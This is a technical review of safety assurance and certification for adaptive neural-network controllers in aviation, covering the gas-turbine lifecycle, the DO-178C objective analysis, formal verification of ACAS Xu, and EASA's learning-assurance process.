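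A separate limiter could enforce the same range of angles on any network by calculating the lowest and highest safe angle for each speed. It could also run on a different computer, where faults in the learning software could not affect it. The fuzzy rules add a readable account of why the controller chose a particular angle within the range. Because the rules are part of the network, extracting them does not involve the approximation that limited rule extraction on the F-15.

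### The gas-turbine study

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applies the whole lifecycle to a network for jet engine control. The main hazard is surge, in which violent pulsations in the airflow reduce thrust or destroy the engine. To guard against it, engineers draw a surge line through the points at which the airflow becomes unstable at each engine speed, then a working line that the engine must not cross (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*). The surge margin measures how close the engine is to instability.

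Kurd and Kelly tested the network in a computer model of the engine. They report that it can adapt to changes such as engine wear, costs less than conventional approaches, and stays within its safety constraints. Safety analysis ran alongside development, as the lifecycle specifies, and produced arguments about the network's own behaviour. The test usefully shows that engineers can follow the method for a realistic control task, but it gives little evidence of how often the controller would fail on a real engine, where the model may be wrong or the sensors faulty.

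Jet engines were also a favourable choice because other researchers had already used fuzzy rules to control an engine's guide vanes, fuel flow and nozzle, and had obtained better performance than with conventional schedules. Kurd and Kelly therefore had good reason to expect readable rules to work. Their study does not show what happens if experts cannot supply such rules.

The network's limits apply to the controller, not to the engine, where surge happens. A vane angle that is safe at steady speed might not be safe during rapid acceleration. *Smooth compositions enhance safety of the fuzzy systems* (2024) reports that designers still lack an effective way to assure safety while a fuzzy-controlled system moves from one state to another, partly because of the way such controllers encode an operator's experience.

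### When the limits themselves are wrong

In the worked example, the worn engine needed 18 degrees but the controller stopped at 16. If wear has also moved the surge line, the limit may be guarding against a danger that no longer exists while exposing the engine to another. The repeatability criterion does not cover this case, because the change is in the engine rather than in the network's behaviour.

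Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that the limits stay fixed during online learning, so unexpected conditions may instantly make them invalid. Their example is an aircraft about to collide. Normal objectives include a surge margin of 6.6 percent in both compressors and a turbine-blade temperature of 813 °C. To get maximum thrust for an escape, the engine might have to run at a margin of 1 percent and a temperature of 1,730 °C. Keeping to the normal values could cause the crash, although the emergency values would be reckless in normal flight.

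They also concede that safety engineers cannot practically work out such limits for controllers with many inputs. If each input has five fuzzy categories and every combination needs a rule, two inputs need 25 rules and seven need 78,125. Engineers cannot treat the controllers separately either, because fuel flow, vane angle and nozzle area all affect the same engine.

A proposed extension lets the system change its limits in flight. It first assesses the current risks and ranks the objectives, so that avoiding a collision comes before preserving the turbine blades. A search algorithm then looks for new controller rules, starting from stored solutions to similar situations. A detailed engine model predicts the effect of each candidate, and the system rejects any that do not reduce the risk enough. Finally, smoothing functions prevent a jolt when the controller switches to the new rules.

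This could help with conditions that engineers have foreseen but do not expect, such as overheated blades. But it gives up the main advantage of the fixed limits, which was that engineers could check them before certification. Safety now depends on the engine model, and Kurd and colleagues suggest using online machine learning to keep that model accurate as the engine changes. Engineers would then have to verify the learning model too. Kurd and colleagues list assuring the model and the automatically generated objectives among the remaining work.

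### Comparison with a conventional controller

Alexander and colleagues suggest a different argument, which does not need a readable network. They divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe regions, and assume that adaptation is meant to make some of the unsafe region safe. The developer then has to show that the adaptive controller behaves much like a conventional one in normal conditions and in abnormal conditions that the conventional one can handle, and that it remains safe in some conditions that the conventional one cannot handle.

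Engineers can check the first two by running both controllers on the same inputs. To check the third, they have to simulate assumed kinds of damage, and Alexander and colleagues asked NASA for guidance on how to define them. Applying their argument to the F-15 would have exposed a problem, because the learning network worsened Pilot B's handling ratings after a stabilator failure that the conventional controller could manage.

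### Networks that interpret images

The York method depends most on initial rules and a network small enough to read. Perception networks, which identify objects in camera images, are far too large to read, and nobody can write usable rules that define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel classed only as "dark" or "light", has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

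Output limits also help much less with pedestrian detection. An engineer can say that a vane angle of 40 degrees is dangerous at a certain speed. But the output "no pedestrian" is acceptable if the road is empty and potentially fatal if it is not, so no limit on the output alone can separate the two cases. A monitor can catch some errors, such as an object that seems to jump 50 metres between frames, but not a pedestrian whom the network never detects.

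The criteria remain useful as headings for a safety case. Developers can still use hazard analysis to decide which situations need more training data, check for unfamiliar inputs, and find out whether retraining has made previously correct outputs wrong. For the function criterion, however, they have to rely largely on the test evidence that Kurd and Kelly considered insufficient. York's later safety-case method for machine learning, AMLAS, does not require the network to consist of readable rules.

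Other researchers have kept parts of the approach for networks with more meaningful inputs. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2018) designed a network that predicts motion on a highway, and tried to guarantee that it would never make certain unsafe suggestions. Such a guarantee is possible because engineers can define the danger in terms of vehicles and lanes.

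Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) surveyed the wider field in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. They narrowed 885 documents to 43, from which they extracted ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for making networks more dependable. They hope to turn such methods into a catalogue of good practice, like those in existing software standards. Kurd and Kelly would want to know what evidence each method provides about the finished network, since a developer could apply all 54 and still have evidence only about the development process.

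Interpretability was still a problem in 2019. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, called it a crucial need for industry, and Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that proving such systems acceptably safe was considered impossible. The idea of combining networks with readable rules has since returned in policy advice. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, recommends funding research on hybrid AI because machine learning alone may not meet the standards of safety-critical fields. In a hybrid system for a car, a perception network might detect objects and pass them to a set of readable driving rules. Engineers could verify a rule that the car must brake for a pedestrian, but the rule would not apply if the network missed the pedestrian.

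## An objective-by-objective test of the aviation software standard

While Kurd and Kelly designed a network to suit a safety case, Wilkinson and colleagues checked whether an adaptive controller could satisfy each objective of the standard that airborne software must already meet. NASA's Langley Research Center carried out the first phase of their study, a survey of adaptive systems, and the manufacturer Honeywell carried out the second, the analysis of the standard. The FAA sponsored the work but did not adopt the findings as policy, so an applicant cannot cite them as an accepted route to certification.

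### Where the software requirements come from

Engineers apply DO-178C only after work under two other documents. They develop the whole system under ARP4754A, published by the standards organisation SAE, and assign each function to items of hardware and software. Alongside this, they use the safety assessment methods in ARP4761 to work out how each function could fail and how likely each failure is. The severity of the failures and the independence of the parts that guard against them determine the assurance level of each function and item.

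Suppose the safety assessment of an adaptive controller shows that a learned gain above 10 could make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system engineers write a requirement that the gain must never exceed 10, and the software team shows under DO-178C that the code enforces it. If the limit should have been 8, the software still passes, because DO-178C takes the system requirements as correct and complete. Rushby's *Certifying for the Unexpected* explains the same division of labour for DO-178B. Engineers analyse the safety of an informal description of the system, and the software must match that description exactly so that it adds no new hazards. For an adaptive controller, the description has to cover everything the controller might learn.

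DO-178C's own objectives follow the software from requirements to tests. Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. They check that each level complies with the one above, is accurate and verifiable, and suits the computer the software will run on. They test the finished program with normal and abnormal inputs, then check the tests. One of the standard's supplements lets developers replace some of the testing with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program will do.

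### A controller that learns in the background

Adaptive systems vary too much for one assessment to cover them all, so Wilkinson and colleagues chose one example, a flight controller that continuously estimates the aircraft's properties by comparing its actual response with the response a model predicts. The controller flies with fixed values and switches to the learned values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command, a detected failure or a signal from a system that monitors the aircraft's health. The two safety requirements are that the learned values stay within ranges chosen in advance to guarantee stability and that the control error shrinks to nearly zero.

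The test used a flight controller because engineers had studied adaptive control since at least the 1960s and used it in weapons such as the JDAM guided bomb. The system also had to be one that software tools could analyse. This ruled out genetic algorithms, which generate random candidate solutions and keep the best, and programs that rewrite their own code while running, because both seemed extremely difficult to model. The analysis also excluded gain scheduling and frozen networks. The results therefore do not apply directly to a camera network trained before release, or to the F-15's second-generation controller, which used each new weight immediately.

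A trigger lets a monitor check the learned values before they affect the control surfaces. But the trigger has to work at the right moment, and Rushby considered such automatic switchover impossible to certify. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn that engineers would have to carefully evaluate the risk of false alarms and missed failures, especially if an alarm started an automatic response.

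The permitted ranges also may not work for every kind of adaptation. If adaptation only improves efficiency, engineers can set a safe range for the learned value and have the system reset it to the midpoint whenever it leaves that range. But when adaptation reconfigures the controls after serious damage, Wilkinson and colleagues concede that setting bounds or providing a backup may be infeasible. Safety would then depend entirely on analysis done before the flight. Their example relies on bounds set in advance, so it suits a controller for limited, foreseeable changes better than one for unforeseen damage.

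### Five safety objectives for the system

The study's first principle is that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe. Honeywell's engineers therefore set five objectives for the whole system before turning to DO-178C. The table lists each objective, the hazard it implies, and the main evidence they proposed.

| Objective | Hazard | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure during development that learning is stable and converges | Learning makes the aircraft diverge, or helps too late | Stability proofs; stated assumptions; limits on learned values and learning time; requirements for monitors and recovery |
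| Ensure that learning stays stable and converges in flight | The aircraft leaves the conditions assumed in the proof | Confidence tool; limits on inputs and learned values; a monitor with recovery logic |
| Let the adaptive algorithm control the aircraft only when appropriate | It takes over a healthy aircraft, or fails to take over a damaged one | Rules for engaging and disengaging, based on health monitoring and confidence tools |
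| Prevent unsafe transients when it engages or disengages | A sudden change of command jolts the aircraft | Gradual fading between controllers; learning before the trigger |
| Prevent it from learning noise or drifting from a good solution | Learned values wander during steady flight | Dead bands; updates only when the data contain enough information |

The first objective involves the most work, because it includes the development activities for the other four. Engineers have to list every assumption behind the stability proof, such as the assumption that the aircraft responds linearly, and provide monitors to detect when one fails. The proof and the monitors have the limits described earlier for Lyapunov methods and confidence tools.

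Learning before the trigger means the controller does not have to move the control surfaces just to collect data while the aircraft is in trouble. This helps if the aircraft has been changing slowly, for example as ice builds up. But if a sudden failure is the trigger, the stored values describe the aircraft before the failure.

Fading can also delay help that is needed quickly. In the one-weight example used earlier, an unwanted motion grows at a rate a and dies away only if the gain is higher than a. Suppose damage raises a to 3, the conventional gain is 2 and the learned gain is 6. If the software raises the gain evenly from 2 to 6 over two seconds, the motion keeps growing for the first half-second, by 28 percent. A ten-second fade lets it grow for 2.5 seconds, to about 3.5 times its original size.

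### Five places where DO-178C becomes difficult

Wilkinson and colleagues analyze DO-178C in an appendix. For each objective, they state its purpose, explain why adaptation makes it harder to meet, and propose a way to meet it. They found that some objectives may be no harder to meet than usual, such as following coding standards and keeping separate programs from interfering with each other. The following five are harder.

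The first is turning system requirements into software requirements without losing the properties that made the system safe. A stability proof may assume that the controller acts continuously, but a computer acts in steps. In the one-weight example with a = 1 and a gain of 10, continuous control makes the unwanted motion die away. If the computer updates its command only four times a second and holds it in between, each step multiplies the motion by about −1.56, so it swings back and forth increasingly widely. At 80 updates a second, the multiplier is 0.89 and the motion dies away. Wilkinson and colleagues propose modelling a digital controller in discrete steps from the start, using the system model itself as the software requirement, and proving that the code preserves the model's stability.

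Developers must also show that the program suits its computer, which includes finishing every calculation on time. The worst-case running time is hard to find if the workload depends on what the system has learned. The F-15's first-generation learning network, for example, could add nodes. If each node took 20 microseconds and the software had 5 milliseconds per cycle, the network could use at most 250 nodes. The proposed solution is to set a limit on computing resources at the system level and enforce it with a monitor, though this also restricts how much the network can learn.

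Tests of the finished program must cover normal and abnormal inputs and, for an adaptive controller, the learned state space. Wilkinson and colleagues expect testing alone to be insufficient, so they suggest using formal methods to choose the test cases and adding Monte Carlo simulations, which try many combinations of conditions. Jacklin shows that the number of simulations grows quickly. Three quantities with five test values each need 5³ = 125 runs (his paper gives 243, which is 3⁵), and ten such quantities would need nearly 10 million. He describes a NASA Langley tool, RASCLE, that needs fewer runs because it searches in the direction where stability falls fastest. This search can find an unstable region quickly but cannot rule out others.

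Every test also needs a correct expected result. The example controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fixed, so a tester can load a chosen set of values and calculate the right output from the system model. But if the same model supplies both the software requirements and the expected results, a mistake in it appears in both, and the software passes. The F-15's wrong engine nozzles were a mistake of this kind. Someone therefore has to validate the model separately against the real aircraft.

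The last of the five is structural coverage, the code-coverage analysis described earlier. At the highest assurance level, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software applies the learned gain only if confidence is high and the gain is within range. The tests must then show that low confidence alone stops the software from applying the gain, and that an out-of-range gain alone does too. Even if the software passes these tests, it may still fail at one of the many permitted gains that nobody tried. Wilkinson and colleagues propose formal proofs that cover every path through the program, but accept that these would still not meet the requirement for individual conditions.

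They did not finish this analysis. Their resources ran out, and for some objectives they could not decide whether adaptation caused special difficulty. They describe a problem with qualifying software tools but propose no technique for it. For instance, a tool that claims to simulate every operating condition of an adaptive controller would itself be hard to qualify.

### More analysis, with two techniques missing

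Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is writing correct and complete requirements for the system. They recommend that engineers first constrain the design so that the safety properties follow from it, then verify that the software implements those constraints. They also recommend relying mainly on mathematical models and proofs, because testing is "insuperable unless guided by analysis". The study finds that this approach fits the existing regulations without major change.

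That finding concerns only the rules, and some of the tools needed to follow them did not yet exist. For example, engineers could not yet fully show that the program in the aircraft's computer conformed to its requirements, or that it always met its deadlines. Few developers knew how to use formal methods. The method was still a proposal, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommended trying it on a real adaptive controller, up to and including flight tests.

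Two techniques were missing altogether. One was a way to divide the learned state space into equivalence classes. In ordinary testing, an equivalence class is a group of inputs that the program handles in the same way, so one test can represent them all. For the one-weight controller, with a = 1 and a delay of 0.05 seconds, gains fall into three classes. The motion grows if the gain is below 1, dies away if it is between 1 and about 31, and oscillates with growing amplitude if it is higher. But if damage raises a to 5, a gain of 3 moves from the safe class to an unsafe one. The classes therefore depend on the condition of the aircraft as well as on the learned values.

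The number of classes also grows quickly. The F-15's second-generation networks had 23 weights in total. Dividing each weight's range into only three parts gives 3²³ combinations, about 94 billion, which would take almost 3,000 years to test at one per second. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest partitioning the space by continuity, which would group neighbouring values where the behaviour changes only gradually. They add that engineers need detailed knowledge of the application to establish any such classes.

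The other missing technique was a way to measure how much of the learned state space the engineers had verified. A simple percentage would be easy to misread. If tests covered 90 percent of the range of each of the 23 weights, they would cover only about 9 percent of the possible combinations. A percentage also counts every combination equally, although the controller may operate mostly in a small part of the space, and the dangerous part may be even smaller.

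### Jacklin's gaps and the 2015 survey

Jacklin had checked DO-178B in a similar way eight years earlier. He sorted its guidance into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive software: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the development records. He did not mark traceability or tool qualification, both of which Wilkinson and colleagues later found difficult. Jacklin asked whether a developer could produce each required item, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues asked what the item had to prove. For example, a developer can produce a table that links requirements to code, but the table may not show that the requirements cover everything the controller could learn.

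Some software developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that developers could produce the required documents but objected that the standard provides no way to measure whether the documents are good enough. The FAA and the engineering representative on each project make that judgement, and they had no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to guide them.

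Nguyen later condensed Jacklin's paper into five gaps:

1. Engineers lack design requirements for adaptive control, including agreed measures of acceptable performance.
2. They have difficulty proving stability.
3. They have no standard high-fidelity simulations for comparing controllers.
4. They need tools that monitor the controller in flight.
5. They have no certification plan for adaptive control.

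For the second gap, Jacklin suggests first testing the learning algorithm on an artificial aircraft model with a single known solution. The test would show that the algorithm can learn correctly in at least one case, but not that it will do so on a real aircraft.

Jacklin also found a problem with redundancy. DO-178B advises developers of safety-critical software to provide some redundancy, preferably with two programs that calculate the same answer in different ways. Two adaptive controllers can produce different outputs even if neither has failed. In the one-weight example, a controller with a learning speed of 2 settles at a gain of 2.73, while one with a learning speed of 8 settles at 4. Both remove the unwanted motion, but their commands differ along the way, and a program that compared them could wrongly report a fault.

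Jacklin's *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006) raises the further concern that the controller may have to restart in flight. Engineers want software in service to behave as it did in the tests. If the restart erases the learned values, the controller returns to its tested starting point, but the aircraft may have been damaged by then.

In a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT, surveyed adaptive control and artificial intelligence in civil aviation and identified certification gaps for each kind of algorithm. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars, one problem they found is that certification requires detailed design documents, which open-source communities often don't keep when developing AI algorithms.

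This problem doesn't arise for the controller that Wilkinson and colleagues chose, because they assume its developer writes it for certification from the start. The survey also treats non-determinism, a term that Wilkinson and colleagues avoid, as an obstacle to showing that a system has no unintended functions. In a conference paper the same year, Bhattacharyya and colleagues offered strategies that they said might overcome the obstacles.

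### Still no certified example

No adaptive flight controller had FAA certification for civil airspace when Jacklin wrote in 2008, and Nguyen reported the same in January 2018. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, June 2024) repeated this but cited earlier works for it, so the statement is weaker evidence about 2024 than its date suggests.

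Konatala and colleagues flew a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a research aircraft certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. The controller repeatedly fits a simple local model to the aircraft's recent response and uses it to choose commands that reduce a running penalty. The team tested it first in simulation, then with the flight hardware, on the aircraft on the ground, and in the air. They describe the flights as the first demonstration of this kind of online learning on an aircraft in that category.

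They checked 11 of the 15 requirements they set. The other four were resistance to turbulence and wind, the quality of the control response, handling qualities and tolerance of engine failure. They tested adaptation indirectly by lowering the flaps or landing gear to change the aircraft's aerodynamics. Pilots make these known changes on every flight, so the tests provide little evidence about unforeseen damage.

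Systems that do not need to learn in flight have come closer to meeting existing standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including recognizing runway signs. A controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft would have to meet level A, two levels higher.

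## Proving properties of a network, and proving them again after a change

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to use mathematical proof to cover what testing cannot. Since their study, software for proving properties of trained networks has become much better, and researchers have often tried it first on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system.

### A 2-gigabyte table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is designed for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to advise the drone to turn or carry on. Its designers scored the possible advice in advance and stored the scores in a table, which was too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training a network to reproduce the scores, then dividing the job among many small networks so that an answer takes no longer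 than a table lookup. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the table at over 2 gigabytes and the 45 networks that can replace it at under 3 megabytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead proposes storing the table's logic as a branching series of yes-or-no tests.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs, 300 neurons in six hidden layers, and about 13,000 weights. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees a second, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

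Earlier versions of the system went through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which also give answers between the tested points. They wanted to prove properties such as this one: if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, for every input with

1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet

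−0.06 ≤ direction of intruder ≤ 0.06 radians

relative heading of intruder ≥ 3.10 radians (π is exactly head-on)

own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

the outputs must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > lowest score among the four turns

A solver looks for a counterexample, an input inside these ranges that breaks the output condition. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the ranges.

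### Two ReLUs by hand

The ACAS Xu networks use an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU outputs its input z unchanged when z is positive (active) and outputs zero when z is negative (inactive). Both cases are linear, so once the solver has assumed a state for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly.

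Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick estimate that considers h₁ and h₂ separately cannot prove this, because each can reach 1, so the estimate only limits their sum to 2. However, h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1 for the same x, and splitting the ReLUs into cases accounts for this.

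| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | Only x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The property holds in every case. The solver needs to split only the first ReLU. If that ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so −x cannot be positive and the second ReLU outputs 0.

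Such shortcuts are essential, because 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that lets the ReLU equations be temporarily wrong while it searches. It repairs them one at a time and splits a ReLU only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

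### From days to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it applied to in just under eight hours. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

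Researchers now compare solvers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds per network on the property that had taken Reluplex 110 hours, though it also ran on newer hardware. Another, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

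Solvers can be wrong too. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the overall winner did so once. SobolBox earned points for 115 ACAS Xu "proofs" based on sampling and optimisation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Many solvers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers, so a result very close to a limit may differ between the proof and the aircraft. The organisers' long-term goal is to require each solver to produce a proof of its result. A certification authority could then rely on a small proof checker instead of a large solver.

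Properties are also unusually easy to write for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For image networks, whose inputs are pixels, engineers usually prove local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same within a small distance of one example. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest grouping similar examples to find larger verified regions. A run-time monitor could then flag any input outside those regions, where the network's answer is unproved but not necessarily dangerous.

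### When the weights change

A proof of this kind holds for one set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the output of the small network to y = 1.2h₁ + h₂. A solver that starts again calculates the quick estimate, 2.2, then splits the first ReLU and calculates maximums of 1.2 and 1 for the two cases. A solver that reuses the old split can skip the quick estimate and do two calculations instead of three. Reusing the split is safe because any ReLU is either active or inactive, whatever the weights, but the solver still has to recalculate the bounds.

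Reusing conclusions is riskier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a solver that records combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. In the small network, the case with only the first ReLU active contained no counterexample because y could not exceed 1. If that ReLU's output weight rises to 1.6, the same case contains a counterexample at x = 1. Each stored conclusion therefore needs its own check after the weights change.

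Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, tested the reuse of splits on ACAS Xu. They first verified the original networks and kept the tree of splits, which in this experiment divided the input ranges rather than the ReLUs. They then rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, as developers do to make networks smaller and faster. They verified the new networks twice, once from scratch and once with their tool, IVAN, which starts from the old tree after removing splits that had helped little. IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as starting from scratch for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast for 8-bit weights. On the harder 16-bit problems, total time fell from 305 seconds to 32.

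Rounding is designed to leave the network's behaviour almost the same. Ugare and colleagues also made random changes to every weight in five image networks and checked 100 properties on each. With changes of 2 percent, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting again. With changes of 10 percent, it was slower than starting again on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. The time saved therefore depends on how much learning has changed the weights, and IVAN may save none after the large changes that damage to an aircraft would require.

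Continuous learning changes a network's weights faster than even a fast solver can verify them. The F-15's second-generation controller changed its weights 80 times a second, so a proof that took one second would describe weights that were 80 updates old. The controller could keep using the last proved weights while the solver checked a newer set, like the background-learning design that Wilkinson and colleagues assessed. The aircraft would then not benefit from the newer weights until the proof finished, and a difficult proof might not finish at all.

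The alternative is to prove the property once for a whole range of weights. In the small network, y stays at or below 1.5 as long as neither output weight exceeds 1.5. Software can enforce that limit, so the network can keep learning without a new proof. Ugare and colleagues derive a related limit for larger networks, within which the old tree of splits still proves the property. To calculate it, they take the margin by which the proof succeeded and divide it by the size of the values entering the last layer. In the small network, the margin is 0.5 and those values reach at most 1, so an output weight can rise by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5.

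Ranges become much harder to use when every layer can change. In a network with seven layers of positive weights and no added constants, raising every weight by 5 percent multiplies the output by 1.05⁷, an increase of about 41 percent. A proof has to allow for this worst case even if learning would never produce it. Some solvers already handle uncertain weights, including NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that competed in 2026. However, the VNN-COMP results are for fixed networks, so the speeds on ACAS Xu do not show how quickly a solver could prove a property of a network that is still learning.

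### Proving the learning rule

An engineer can also treat the weights as variables and prove properties of the rule that changes them. The stability proof for the one-weight controller was derived this way by hand, and Tiwari automated part of the work for flight controllers. His main example uses model reference adaptive control, in which, as on the F-15, the controller adapts until the aircraft responds like a reference model. His equations represent the aircraft's state by its roll, pitch and yaw rates.

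The engineer supplies templates, formulas with some numbers left blank, for both the assumptions and the guarantee. Software then looks for values that make the guarantee hold in every state the assumptions allow. For the one-weight controller, where x' = (a − k)x and k' = γx², a suitable template is

V = x²/2 + (k − p)²/(2q)

with p and q left blank. The question is whether there exist a p and a positive q such that V never increases, for all x and all k. Its rate of change is

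V' = x² × [(a − pγ/q) + k(γ/q − 1)]

Since k can be any number, the term containing it must be zero, so q = γ. The remaining term, x²(a − p), is never positive if p is at least a. This agrees with the proof by hand, which used p = a + c. Tiwari gave questions of this "exists, for all" form to the program QEPCAD.

The proof covers every value the weights can take, so engineers don't need to repeat it after each update. They have to repeat it only if they change the design, and Tiwari's *Symbolic Verification of Adaptive Systems* lists this as a step the method supports. But QEPCAD accepts only polynomial equations and inequalities, so engineers have to describe the aircraft, the network and the learning rule in that form. The proof applies to a real aircraft only as far as the equations and the assumptions in the templates do.

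*Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík, 2020) uses a polynomial model of an F-16's pitching motion at constant speed, with the angle of attack and pitch rate confined to fixed ranges. The model reduces the adaptive part to a single learned value and replaces an absolute value in the learning rule with a square. The method searches all permitted starting states for the one that ends furthest from the target after a fixed time, which was ten seconds in the first test. It assumes that an easier version of this search problem has the same answer as the original.

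The method can find failures that simulation misses. Wagner and colleagues describe certain combinations of parameters that make the aircraft unstable, which simulations can miss if they test too few combinations. They also examined an aircraft whose control surface had lost 60 percent of its effect. These results are useful, but they apply to a rule with one learned value, whereas the F-15's second-generation networks had 23 weights.

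### The code and the property

Proofs about weights or learning rules don't cover the program that runs the network. In ACAS Xu, this program must choose the right one of the 45 networks, scale the inputs and pick the advice with the lowest score. If it picked the highest score by mistake, the drone would receive the worst available advice even though every proof about the weights was still true.

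Ordinary program verification can rule out such mistakes, but it used to be very slow. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI tools that write machine-checked proofs have since reduced the effort required. For an adaptive controller, similar proofs could show that the code applies the learning rule as written and keeps the weights within their limits, but not that the learned weights are good.

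A proof also cannot show that engineers chose the right property, and one of the ten properties in the Reluplex study was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

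The head-on property has the opposite weakness, because a network can satisfy it and still let the aircraft collide. At the speeds it specifies, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in at most 0.93 seconds. A strong turn that begins immediately moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet in that time, which may be too little to avoid a collision if the aircraft are at the same height. The property also allows the network to advise "clear of conflict" at 5,000 feet, when a turn could be more effective. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

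## Aviation rules for networks frozen after training

A proof or test result holds only for the weights that engineers checked. Aviation regulators have so far avoided the problem of changing weights by concentrating on frozen networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out a process for these networks in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). At Level 1, AI assists a person, who makes and carries out every decision. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. The paper is not binding, but it shows applicants what the agency is likely to expect.

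The agency calls its approach learning assurance. It covers all the planned activities used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in their data and training. The finished network must meet its requirements, generalise (perform well enough on data not used in training) and handle adverse conditions. Existing standards still apply to the system around the network and to the program that runs it.

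### Two Vs make a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, in which requirements lead down to code and tests lead back up. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers train a network and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they transfer it to the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The York lifecycle was also a W, but its second half dealt with how far the learned rules might still change. In EASA's process, the weights are final before the second half begins.

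| Step | Main work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the network must do and under which conditions | Requirements for the network and its data; a defined operational design domain; expert reviews |
| Data management | Collect, label, prepare and divide the data | Three data sets; records of origin and processing; analyses of completeness and representativeness |
| Training | Choose a type of network and a learning algorithm, then train and compare candidates | Training curves; results on validation data; a check that training is reproducible |
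| Verification of the trained network | Test it on unseen data, with disturbed inputs and in adverse conditions | Test results; a limit on the error to expect in service; stability and robustness results |
| Implementation | Freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's computer | A record of each conversion and its effect; limits on memory, running time and differences in output |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeat the tests there, then connect the real sensors | A comparison with the trained network; test results for the integrated system; coverage analyses |

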